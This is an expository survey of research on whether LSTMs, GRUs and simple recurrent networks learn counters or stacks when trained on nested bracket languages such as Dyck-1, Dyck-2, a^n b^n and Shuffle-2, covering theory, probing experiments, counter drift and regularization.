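# Bracket counts and stack depth inside recurrent networks trained on nested formal languages

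## Nested brackets, counters, stacks and the LSTM

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its internal state, a fixed-length vector that is its only record of what came before. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 and which was for years a common choice for machine translation and text prediction. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are mostly right, but it doesn't produce a readable description of how the network computes them.

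Nested brackets are useful for studying what a recurrent network stores, because one can work out exactly what a correct procedure has to store at every point in the string, which nobody can do for a paragraph of English. Researchers have therefore trained small recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs, on artificial bracket languages and tried to recover from the internal state either the number of open brackets or the full list of them. Researchers disagree about whether success at this means that the network handles hierarchy, or only that it has some procedure good enough for strings like those in its training set.

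### Depth and the list of open brackets

A formal language is a (usually infinite) set of strings over a fixed, finite alphabet. Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings with one bracket type: it includes `()(())` but not `())(`. Dyck-2 has two types, here round and square, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so `([])` is in Dyck-2 but `([)]` is not. Dyck-n has n types. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives one small grammar for the whole family, which starts from the symbol S and allows any S to be replaced by nothing, by SS, or by an opening bracket, another S and the closing bracket of the same type.

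The nesting depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The table follows the string `([()])[]`, the example of a word with maximum depth 3 in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020).

| Step | Symbol | Depth | Open brackets, oldest first | What may legally come next |
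|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| 3 | `(` | 3 | `( [ (` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| 4 | `)` | 2 | `( [` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| 5 | `]` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | none | any opening bracket, or the end |
| 7 | `[` | 1 | `[` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| 8 | `]` | 0 | none | any opening bracket, or the end |

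Steps 2 and 4 have the same list of open brackets, although two more symbols have gone by. Once a pair closes, nothing inside it can affect what comes later. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) conclude in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* that the network therefore needs to keep only the list of types of the brackets still open. This list is a stack, which is an ordered list where only the most recently added item can be read or removed.

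### Where one counter is enough and where counters fail

A counter is a simpler memory than a stack because it holds only a single number. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) allows it three operations: adding a fixed amount, subtracting a fixed amount and comparing with zero. These are enough to recognize Dyck-1, which has only one bracket type, so open brackets are interchangeable and only their number needs to be stored. A recognizer adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. It rejects the string if a closing bracket arrives while the count is zero, or if the count is above zero at the end.

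Dyck-2 breaks this. Take the prefixes `([` and `[(`. Both have depth 2. If a closing bracket comes next, it has to be `]` after the first and `)` after the second, and a depth counter cannot tell the two apart. Nor does it help to keep one counter for each type, because both prefixes leave one round and one square bracket open. (Two such counters do decide a looser language, Shuffle-2, in which brackets of different types may cross.)

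A counting argument by Weiss and colleagues rules out a cleverer use of counters. Consider a machine with q internal states and k counters that change by at most one per symbol. After n symbols each counter lies between −n and n, so the machine can be in at most q(2n+1)^k different configurations. With two bracket types there are 2^n different strings of n opening brackets, and each requires its own sequence of closing brackets. For large enough n, 2^n exceeds q(2n+1)^k, so two different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration, and it treats them alike from then on. With ten states and two counters this happens by the thirteenth symbol at the latest, when there are 8,192 strings but at most 7,290 configurations. Weiss and colleagues prove the result for palindromes, and Merrill states the same conclusion for Dyck languages with two or more bracket types.

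The argument assumes one update per symbol. With unlimited time between symbols, two counters can carry out any computation, which is why *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) covers only machines that work in step with their input. Recurrent networks as normally run have the same restriction. Two counters can also easily recognize strings of some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's, which is impossible for a single stack, so counters are not just a weaker kind of stack.

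Dyck-2 becomes easier if the depth is limited. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write Dyck-(k,m) for correctly nested brackets of k types with depth at most m. For two types and a depth limit of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, including the empty one. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can give each stack its own state and look up the next state in a table, so it needs neither a counter nor a general-purpose stack. The number of states grows fast with the limit (2,047 for a limit of ten), but it is finite for any fixed limit, and the strings can be any length.

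Every real network is finite. As Hewitt and colleagues note, a network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(pd) distinct states, so it cannot handle full Dyck-2 however it is trained. It cannot count without limit either, but counting takes far less memory than a stack. A count of 1,000 fits in ten bits, while a stack of 1,000 brackets of two types takes 1,000 bits. One classical construction packs a stack into a single number by dividing it by four at each push, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold only about 15 pushes this way. An experiment can therefore show at most that an LSTM's memory behaves like a stack up to some depth.

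Researchers chose brackets because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained by intersecting some Dyck language with a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) and then relabelling the symbols. A context-free language is one that a grammar can generate with rules that each rewrite a single symbol regardless of its neighbours, and linguists have long used such grammars to describe nested phrases. Two bracket types are enough, though the strings become more deeply nested. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) show in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* how to spell the brackets of any Dyck-n in Dyck-2 by writing each type's number in binary. With four types, the second opening bracket becomes `([` and its partner `])`, and every string doubles in depth. These results describe the languages themselves and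 do not guarantee that a network which has learned Dyck-2 could learn some other context-free language as easily.

### The networks

The simple recurrent network has one state vector h. Write x for the vector that stands for the current symbol, W and U for matrices of trained weights, b for a vector of trained constants and t for the step. The update is:

```
hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The whole state passes through it at every step, so a running total cannot grow beyond that range.

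The LSTM keeps two vectors. The cell state c is its internal memory. The hidden state h is what it passes to its output and to its own next step. Six equations govern the update, where σ is a function that squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry:

```
fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)        forget gate
iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)        input gate
oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)        output gate
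gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)     candidate
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ               cell state
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                     hidden state
```

Each gate is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each entry of the cell state. The forget gate sets how much of the old value is kept, so 1 keeps all of it and 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, a proposed change between −1 and 1, is added to the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state. All three gates depend on the current symbol and the previous hidden state, so the network can process the same bracket differently depending on what came before it.

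The LSTM's cell-state update adds the new contribution to the old value without squashing the sum. When the forget and input gates are both 1, a candidate of +1 or −1 makes the cell count up or down. The LSTM can also store a short stack if its gates open and close at the right moments.

Unlike the cell state c, the hidden state h passes through tanh, which makes larger counts hard to tell apart. A cell value of 5 becomes 0.99991 and a value of 6 becomes 0.99999, though zero remains easy to distinguish from non-zero. The cell state is therefore the natural place to look for depth, and results for c and h may differ.

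A third design, the GRU (gated recurrent unit), has gates but only one state vector. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. Researchers often compare the GRU with the LSTM because it has similar gates but no room for an open-ended count.

### Three ways to set the task

In the textbook task, whole-string acceptance, the network reads the entire string and then classifies it as in the language or not. It recognises the language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. Training for this task requires examples of strings in the language and strings outside it.

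In the next-character task, the network is given only correct strings. After each symbol, it outputs the full set of symbols that may legally follow, as in the last column of the table above. Felix Gers and Schmidhuber used this format for LSTMs in 2001, and Suzgun and colleagues and Bhattamishra and colleagues adopted it from them. The network gives each symbol a score between 0 and 1, a score above 0.5 counts as "allowed", and a string counts as correct only if every set is exactly right. This measure is strict, since a network that is right at 99% of steps, with its errors scattered at random, would get only about 60% of 50-symbol strings right.

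This differs from ordinary language modelling, in which the target is the single symbol that came next. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) argues against language modelling here because it forces the experimenter to invent probabilities for a language that has none, and because it leaves a depth limit ambiguous. If no training string goes deeper than ten, a language model has to infer that an opening bracket at depth ten is illegal only from the absence of examples, and it may just as reasonably learn the language with no depth limit. In the next-character task, the target at depth ten omits the opening brackets.

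The targets do not include the depth, however. Below any depth limit, they depend only on the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, or on there being none. Depths 3 and 30 have the same target if the same type is on top. So if a network trained this way encodes depth in its state, it does so without having been given depth as a label.

The third format is the bracket-closing task, which Sennhauser and Berwick use. The experimenter stops the string just before a closing bracket, and the network outputs only that bracket's type. With two types, guessing is right half the time. Many cases need no memory, because if the last symbol was an opening bracket, the answer is its partner. In an even easier version, Suzgun and colleagues removed only the final symbol of each Dyck-2 string, and an LSTM with four hidden units learned to supply it perfectly. But exactly one bracket is open at that point,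 and two counters are enough to find its type, so the perfect score is not evidence of a stack.

Much of the literature uses the next-character format. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) chose it because acceptance training needs incorrect strings, and it is difficult to design a set of them that rules out shortcuts. In Dyck-2, for example, if the incorrect strings are random sequences of 20 brackets, a network that tracks depth and ignores bracket types would reject more than 98% of them. Making a single edit to a correct string does not solve the problem either. Inserting, deleting or replacing one bracket always leaves some type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which two counters can detect. A string such as `([)]`, which passes every count and fails only on order, is at least two edits away from any correct string.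 Next-character training does not need incorrect strings, and in principle it can still test membership. As Altabaa and colleagues point out, a string is in the language exactly when each of its symbols is legal where it stands, so a network that correctly predicts every set of legal next characters also decides membership.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object to this substitution. They argue that formal language theory is about machines that accept or reject strings, so results on substitute tasks only loosely support claims about such machines. They instead train networks directly to accept or reject. Half of their candidate negative strings are random and half are correct strings with random edits, usually very few, so counters alone could reject many of them. On Dyck-(2,3), with training strings of up to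 40 symbols and test strings of up to 500, their LSTMs averaged 91% under the most favourable training objective, and the best reached 98%. Adding next-character targets to the training did not reliably help across languages and architectures.

This objection seems right for claims about which languages an architecture can recognise. But the next-character task has an advantage for studying internal states, because the network needs a usable state after every symbol, whereas acceptance requires only one yes-or-no answer at the end of the string. In either case, a score in one format is little guide to performance in another.

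### Probes

To find out what a trained network's state contains, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from that state. Sennhauser and Berwick describe the usual procedure. They train an LSTM on the bracket-closing task, then freeze its weights so that its state can't change to suit the probe. They run strings through the LSTM, record the hidden and cell states, and train a new output layer to predict, say, the depth at each point. For a list, such as the preceding brackets, the probe is itself a small LSTM that produces the items one at a time. If the probe does well on new strings, the quantity is decodable from the state.

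Depth is all the hierarchy there is to track in Dyck-1, but Dyck-2 also requires tracking the types of the open brackets. Since `([` and `[(` have the same depth, a network with only a counter would pass the depth probe perfectly without tracking the hierarchy of Dyck-2. Decoding the types of the open brackets in order is a stronger result, but the information might still sit in the state without affecting the output. Ruling that out requires an intervention, which means changing part of the state while the network runs and checking whether its answers change as predicted. The network might also use a bounded shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers only up to the lengths or depths of the training strings. Within that range, its probe results could look just like those of a stack. Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered both the depth and the open brackets from their LSTMs, but still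 wrote that the exact mechanism was not entirely clear.

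## Counters in the cell state of networks trained on a^n b^n

Each string in the language a^n b^n is one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. If a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, these are the Dyck-1 strings that open all their brackets before closing any, so the nesting depth rises to n and then falls back to zero. Paul Rodriguez reported in 2001 that simple recurrent networks can learn this language by counting, and in the same year Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on it and on a^n b^n c^n. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues explained why the LSTM's equations suit counting better than the GRU's, then looked for counters in trained networks.

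### Gate settings that count

One entry of the cell state is enough for one counter. These are the settings that Weiss and colleagues describe:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

For a^n b^n, each a adds one to a counter in the cell state and each b subtracts one, so on aaabbb the counter runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The network also has to remember whether it has seen a b yet, because abab ends at zero too but is not in the language. For a^n b^n c^n, it needs two counters. Each a raises the first, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second.

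Every setting in the table is at an extreme of a gate's range. The squashing functions never quite reach their extremes, but large inputs bring them close. For example, σ(5) is 0.9933 and σ(10) is 0.99995. A gate this close to an extreme is called saturated, and it is fairly easy to keep there because further changes in its input hardly move it.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a three-unit LSTM for a^n b^n by hand. Its input and forget gates have constant inputs of 127, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to a gate value of exactly 1. One cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The other two hold a constant 1, which the output gate reveals or hides to signal which part of the string the network is in. The network gets every string right up to n = 1,500, the largest n tested, and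 by construction it does so for any n as long as the arithmetic is exact.

### Why the simple network and the GRU run out of room

One can try to make a unit in a simple recurrent network count by giving its previous value a weight of 1 and adding a fixed amount for each a, but the tanh applied at every step compresses the sum. If each a adds 0.1, the unit reaches 0.29 after three a's, 0.44 after five and 0.59 after ten, and it never passes about 0.61. A single b, which subtracts 0.1, then moves it from 0.59 to 0.45, undoing nearly five a's. A smaller step postpones the problem. Weiss and colleagues expect that training could find a step small enough for the strings in the training set, but that longer strings would soon exceed the range in which the unit counts reliably.

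Weiss and colleagues prove that the simple network can't spread its count over several units like the digits of a binary number, at least for three or more digits when one symbol has to raise the count and another has to lower it. In their proof, a positive value stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. Before tanh, which preserves signs, each unit's new value is the sum of one part that depends on the old state and another that depends on the symbol. Swapping the "down" symbol for the "up" symbol therefore shifts the middle digit's sum by the same amount in every state. From a count of 1 (001), "up" must give 010 and "down" must give 000, so the shift has to be positive. But from a count of 3 (011), "up" must give 100 and "down" must give 010, so the same shift has to be negative.

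A GRU averages the old value with the candidate, so it can add something only by shrinking what is already there. If the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the candidate is 1, the state after n a's is 1 − 0.9^n. The first a adds 0.1 and the fiftieth adds about 0.0006. To count, the gate also has to stay at a precise middle value, because at its extremes it either keeps the old value or overwrites it.

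A simple network can count without a built-in limit if it replaces tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It does this by totalling the increases in one unit and the decreases in another. However, such networks are notoriously hard to train.

### Where the trained networks failed

Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject whole strings, and continued training until the networks made no errors on a held-out set. They then looked for the n at which each network failed.

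| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100 | Correct up to n = 256, then rejects a^n b^n and accepts a^n b^(n+1) | Accepts a^n b^(n+1) above n = 38 and a^n b^(n+2) above n = 97; rejects a^n b^n above n = 198 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 50 | Correct up to n = 100, then also accepts a^n b^(n+1) c^n; rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 120 | Accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects a^n b^n c^n above n = 63 |

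The GRU made mistakes even at lengths it had trained on. On random test sets of 1,000 strings, the LSTM scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. In these sets, n went up to 200 for a^n b^n and 150 for a^n b^n c^n, and a random offset between −2 and 2 changed the length of each block of letters. If all five offsets were equally likely, only about one string in five of the first set belonged to the language, and one in 25 of the second. A network that rejected every string would then have scored about 80% on the first set and 96% on the second. On a^n b^n c^n, the GRU would therefore have done worse than this baseline, and the LSTM only about 2.6 percentage points better.

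Plots of the internal state give more direct evidence for a counter. On a^1000 b^1000, ten times the longest training string, the LSTM gave the wrong answer, but its plot still shows some cell entries counting. On a^100 b^100 c^100, two entries stand out, as the two-counter solution predicts. In the GRU trained on a^n b^n, some entries may have counted over a limited range, but they became erratic at around the 1,750th symbol, long after the network had started to misclassify strings. These plots show that the LSTM's state follows the count, but without an intervention they can't show that its output depends on it.

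### Drift

Weiss and colleagues attribute the failures of networks with a visible counter to gates that are not fully saturated. In their example, a counter adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b, so after a^n b^n it holds 0.99n − 0.98n = 0.01n instead of zero. The network has to treat some range of values around zero as zero, and 0.01n falls outside any fixed range once n is large enough.

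If the cut-off is 0.5, about half a step, the network rejects a^n b^n from n = 50 onwards. One extra b brings the value to 0.01n − 0.98, which is within 0.5 of zero for n from 49 to 147, so the network accepts a^n b^(n+1) for those n. The trained LSTM failed in the same way. If its cut-off was also half a step, a failure soon after n = 256 means that its upward and downward steps differed by only about 0.2%.

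A forget gate slightly below 1 does more damage, because it shrinks the whole count at every step. With a forget gate of f and steps of exactly 1, the value at the end of a^n b^n is −(1 − f^n)²/(1 − f). For f = 0.999, this is roughly −0.001n² while n is small, and it falls below −0.5 at n = 23. The count reaches zero too early, so the network accepts strings that are one b short.

Some training runs come much closer to an exact counter. In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) trained networks with two or three units to predict the next character in a^n b^n strings, with n up to 10. Some of their LSTMs had peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly as well as through the hidden state. Two of the 20 peephole LSTMs were still correct at n = 100,000, the largest n tested. If the final count can be off by at most half a step, the steps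 up and down must match to within about five parts in a million.

Fun and colleagues plotted the two cell values of one of their best peephole networks on a string with n = 14. Each a moves the state by about 0.4 in the same direction. The first b shifts the other coordinate and moves the state back one step. Each later b moves it back another step, until the state is near its starting height and the network predicts the end of the string. The best GRU's state moves in a similar way, but its steps get smaller with each a.

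The architectures differ less clearly in their overall results than in these two plots. LSTMs without peepholes reached n = 19 on average and 32 at best, while GRUs with two units averaged 5 but reached 40 at best. Fun and colleagues also gave a GRU separate input and forget gates, which in principle removes the obstacle to counting, but it did no better than the ordinary GRU. So the update rule limits what a GRU can represent, but it doesn't fully explain which networks learn to count.

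### Reading the count from c and from h

Large counts produce nearly identical values in the hidden state h. With the output gate open, counts of 3, 4 and 5 in the cell state c give hidden values of tanh(3) = 0.9951, tanh(4) = 0.9993 and tanh(5) = 0.9999. Going from 3 to 4 changes h by 0.0043, and going from 4 to 5 changes it by 0.0006. Each further change is about seven times smaller than the one before, and in 32-bit arithmetic every cell value from 10 upwards gives an h of exactly 1. A linear probe can recover the count from c, but a probe on h has to separate values that are nearly or completely identical, unless the network keeps its cell values small, as a network that counts in steps of 0.4 does at first.

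Recognizing a^n b^n may not require the large values, since the network's output depends on whether the count is zero. But Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM with the usual tanh output cannot reliably compare two large counters.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, argue that a saturated hidden state keeps the gates steady, which makes the counting steps consistent, but can also prevent the classifier from tracking the count. The classifier receives only the hidden state, so it cannot distinguish successive counts once their hidden states differ by less than its numerical precision. The paper's plots of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1 also show the cell counting through a run of opening brackets and then losing the count when a closing bracket arrives.

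Dave and colleagues tested how much a high score depends on easy negative examples. They trained LSTMs for a^n b^n c^n on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with ten random starts for each condition. Mean accuracy was 99.3% with random strings as negatives, but fell to 74.4% with near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n. They also froze other LSTMs at their random initial weights and trained only the final classifier. These averaged 93.1% with random negatives and 74.5% with near misses. Training the recurrent weights therefore did not improve mean accuracy on near misses, although the best trained network reached 87.5% and the best frozen one 75.6%.

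The limited precision of h can't fully explain that drop. On a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n, an exact pair of counters ends at −2 and 1, and tanh clearly separates both values from zero. The networks that failed must have lost the count in the cell or never kept a proper one.

### What LSTMs can compute when their gates are perfect

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, bounds the number of values the cell state of an idealised LSTM can take. He multiplies all the network's weights by a number N and lets N go to infinity, which pushes every gate to 0 or 1 and every candidate to −1 or 1. Each step then changes a cell value c to ac + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1. This adds at most two possible values per step, one above the old maximum and one below the old minimum. After n symbols, k cells, like k counters, therefore have at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of values, which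 can be distinguished using a number of bits proportional to log n.

In the same limit, a simple network with k units has at most 2^k states and a GRU at most 3^k, regardless of string length, so both accept exactly the regular languages. The idealised LSTM can accept more languages, but only those that a machine can recognise in real time with memory that grows like log n for a string of length n. Merrill first called these the real-time counter languages, but later corrected himself because whether that is true depends on the definition of a counter machine. The idealised LSTM cannot accept the language of strings followed by a marker and their own reversal, for the same reason that counters fail on Dyck-2.

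Merrill assumes that the number of bits per value grows with log n, so longer strings get more precise arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so even a perfect counter with steps of 1 stops there. "Unbounded" counting in this literature means counting with a limit far higher than any test string requires.

Real networks can also do things that the idealised ones cannot. Merrill trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, each with two units, to predict the next symbol in strings of the form a^n b^n c, where c marks the end. He trained them with n from 5 to 1,000 and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. All three predicted the c perfectly and had an overall accuracy of at least 99.9%, although in theory the simple network and the GRU should be unable to count. He suggests that next-symbol prediction is easier to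 learn from than the accept-or-reject task Weiss and colleagues used. When he added a small amount of random noise to the networks' state, the LSTM stayed at 99.9%, but the simple network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%, apparently because they stored their counts as differences too small to survive the noise. Their shortcut had a limited range, but that range extended to at least twice the length of the longest training string.

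Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, keep the idealisation and classify more architectures by how fast their memory grows with input length n. Memory stays constant for the simple network and the GRU, grows like log n for the LSTM, and grows like n for a network with an attached stack. They leave networks with unsaturated gates to future work.

Their hierarchy also separates networks whose gates can depend on their counters from networks whose gates cannot. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) resembles an LSTM, but its gates depend only on the last few input symbols, not on the hidden state. It can count a's minus b's, but it can't react when the count returns to zero. It therefore can't recognize the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n and continue with anything. For example, when j is larger than the QRNN's window, a^j b^j a^j b^j a^j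 b^j is in the language and a^j b^(j−1) a^j b^(j+1) a^j b^j is not. Both strings produce the same additions and subtractions in a different order, so the totals are equal. Any counters reset along the way also end with equal values, because the strings share the same ending. An LSTM can detect the first return to zero, because its gates read the hidden state, and it can store that fact in another cell.

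Recognizing balanced brackets requires the same ability, since a network has to reject `())(` even though the bracket count ends at zero. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on strings of 64 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. They found that one-layer QRNNs did worse than LSTMs on the a^n b^n language with arbitrary endings. They reran the experiments after discovering that they had first used a weaker kind of QRNN, but the overall pattern held.

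### Whether training finds an exact counter

Gradient descent might not find the counters that an architecture could hold according to these theories. Even a single linear unit, whose value h becomes uh + p after an opening bracket and uh + q after a closing one, counts exactly only if u is 1 and q is −p. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) tested several types of network on Dyck-1 strings of 2,000 symbols and recorded where each one first went wrong. Their best model was a ReLU network, and they point out that a ReLU unit behaves like a linear one on correct strings, where the count never goes below zero.

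*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) proves which conditions are necessary and sufficient for counting in linear recurrent networks, then checks the weights of trained networks against them. The trained networks did not fully meet the conditions, though they came closer as the training strings got longer. According to Lan and colleagues, another 2023 study by El-Naggar and others showed that, in networks with a single ReLU layer, the usual loss functions do not reach their minimum at the exact counting solution. If so, more training would not necessarily produce exact counting.

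Lan and colleagues make the same case for LSTMs by comparing trained networks with their hand-built one. They trained LSTMs of the same size on a^n b^n in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random starting weights and the methods used to prevent overfitting. The configuration with the best validation score had trained on strings up to n = 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept a^n b^(n−1). One of its cells was clearly counting, but its value fell slightly below zero towards the end of the string. By the arithmetic above, a forget gate of about 0.9999 would be enough to cause this error, although Lan and colleagues did not trace it to a particular gate.

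The training loss could hardly have corrected this error, because long strings were so rare. The training strings came from a random process that stops with probability 0.3 at each stage, so only about five strings in a trillion have n of 73 or more. The exact network and the trained one had the same loss to three digits, 0.358. Another trained network, selected from runs without early stopping, had a slightly lower loss of 0.357 but was much worse on long strings, because it had fitted the accidental frequencies of short strings in the sample.

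The standard remedy for overfitting is a penalty on large weights, based on either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). This works against a counter, which relies on large weights to saturate its gates. With a light L1 penalty, the exact network scored 250 and the trained network scored 16.7, where lower is better.

Lan and colleagues propose a different penalty, the number of bits needed to write the network down. This follows the principle of minimum description length, under which the best hypothesis is the one that minimizes the combined length of its own description and the description of the data given that hypothesis. They write each weight as a fraction. A weight of 127 takes fewer than 20 bits and a weight of 0.731 takes more than 40, so large round numbers need fewer bits than finely tuned small ones. By this measure the exact network scored 3,920 and the trained one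 5,880. In the region they searched around the exact network, that network was the best point under the new measure, whereas under L2 the best point was a neighbour with 99.87% accuracy.

That last gap is small, and the search covered only a few random directions around each network, so there may be other exact solutions that L1 or L2 would favour. The new measure also changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary search instead of gradients and produced small networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and several related languages. The networks are simple enough that the researchers could prove many of them correct for inputs of any length. This shows that a learning procedure can find exact counters, but the networks were free-form designs, not LSTMs.

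*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) compares an exact network for a^n b^n with networks trained by gradient descent. Without a regularization penalty, the trained network reached a slightly lower training loss than the exact network (1,529 against 1,532), but its weights took about twenty times as many bits to encode. Its loss on the test strings was only 0.2% above the optimum. An inexact counter can score nearly as well as an exact one on any test where long strings are rare.

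Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, used meta-learning to search for starting weights from which a network can learn a new language from a few examples. LSTMs meta-trained on a single language that requires counting, such as a^n b^n c^n, later learned other languages just as well as LSTMs meta-trained on 5,000 different ones. Meta-training on regular languages helped much less, and GRUs did not benefit from any of the meta-training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training had given the LSTMs a reusable counter.

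This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not look for a counter in the hidden layers. The argument relies heavily on the claim that GRUs cannot count, although Merrill had trained two-unit GRUs that counted past 2,000. The main comparisons also cover only strings up to length 10, which are short enough for a GRU to count in principle. The GRUs may therefore have failed to benefit because the architectures differ in how easily they learn to count, or in some other way.

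## Networks trained on one bracket type and on interleaved types

In most bracket strings the depth rises and falls many times, rather than once each as in a^n b^n, and a network has to keep the count right throughout. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) took an early look inside an LSTM trained on such strings. They used brackets as the proof of concept for their tool, also called LSTMVis, which plots every entry of a recurrent network's state as the network reads a text.

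### Digits that name the level

The LSTM had two layers of 300 units and learned to predict the next symbol in strings of parentheses and digits, nested at most four deep. Digits appear at random positions, but each must equal the nesting depth at that point, as in `(1(22)1)0`. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold. The tool finds the state entries that stay above the threshold for the whole stretch, then lists the 50 other stretches in the data with the most similar sets of entries above the threshold.

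Strobelt and colleagues marked `(4`, the start of a passage at level four. Several cell-state entries were above the threshold there, and the matches were other level-four passages of varying length, such as `(444`. The plot also shows that the state changes mostly at brackets rather than at digits.

However, this training in effect taught the network the depth, because predicting a digit required the level and each digit it read gave the level directly. With only five possible levels, the network also did not have to count. A cell that switches on only at level four would pass the threshold test as well as a counter that had reached four. The tool is meant for generating hypotheses, and Strobelt and colleagues, discussing another use of it on English phrases, write that it cannot confirm or deny such hypotheses.

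### Counters that turn many times

In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues removed this help. They used the next-character task with no digits, depth limit or end symbol. Opening brackets are then legal at every step, and in Dyck-1 a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth is above zero. After each symbol, the network is in effect trained on a yes-or-no answer to whether the depth is above zero.

Suzgun and colleagues wanted to know whether LSTMs can learn "dynamic counting", in which a counter can switch between going up and going down any number of times. Each switch is called a turn. A counter makes one turn on `aaabbb`, and each of the two counters for a^n b^n c^n also makes one. A counter makes five turns on `()()()`, and there is no limit on the number of turns in a Dyck-1 string. Weiss and colleagues had found counters in trained LSTMs, but only for languages in which each counter turns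 once.

A one-turn language tolerates more counting error than Dyck-1 because the network never has to count up again after the first b, and it has to recognize zero only once, at the end. In Dyck-1, each closing bracket has to return the state to where it was before its partner opened, whatever came earlier, and the network has to recognize zero every time the depth returns to it. Small errors also carry over from one group of brackets to the next. If an opening bracket raises the count slightly more than a closing bracket lowers it, fifty separate pairs in a row, whose depth never exceeds one, leave the same error as fifty nested pairs.

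### Interleaved brackets

The same paper introduced the Shuffle-k languages to the study of neural networks. A Shuffle-k string is any interleaving of k balanced strings, each with its own bracket type, that keeps the symbols of each string in order. For example, interleaving `()` with `[]` can give `([)]`, which is in Shuffle-2 but not in Dyck-2. The string `(][)` is in neither, because its square bracket closes before it opens.

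Every Dyck-2 string is also a Shuffle-2 string, but the network has to give different answers for it. These are the closing brackets that may follow each symbol of `([])`:

| Symbol read | Legal closing brackets in Dyck-2 | Legal closing brackets in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `)` | `)` |
| `[` | `]` | `)` or `]` |
| `]` | `)` | `)` |
| `)` | none | none |

After the second symbol, both bracket types are open. In Shuffle-2 either may close next, but in Dyck-2 only the square bracket may close, because it opened last. Two counters are therefore enough for Shuffle-2 but not for Dyck-2.

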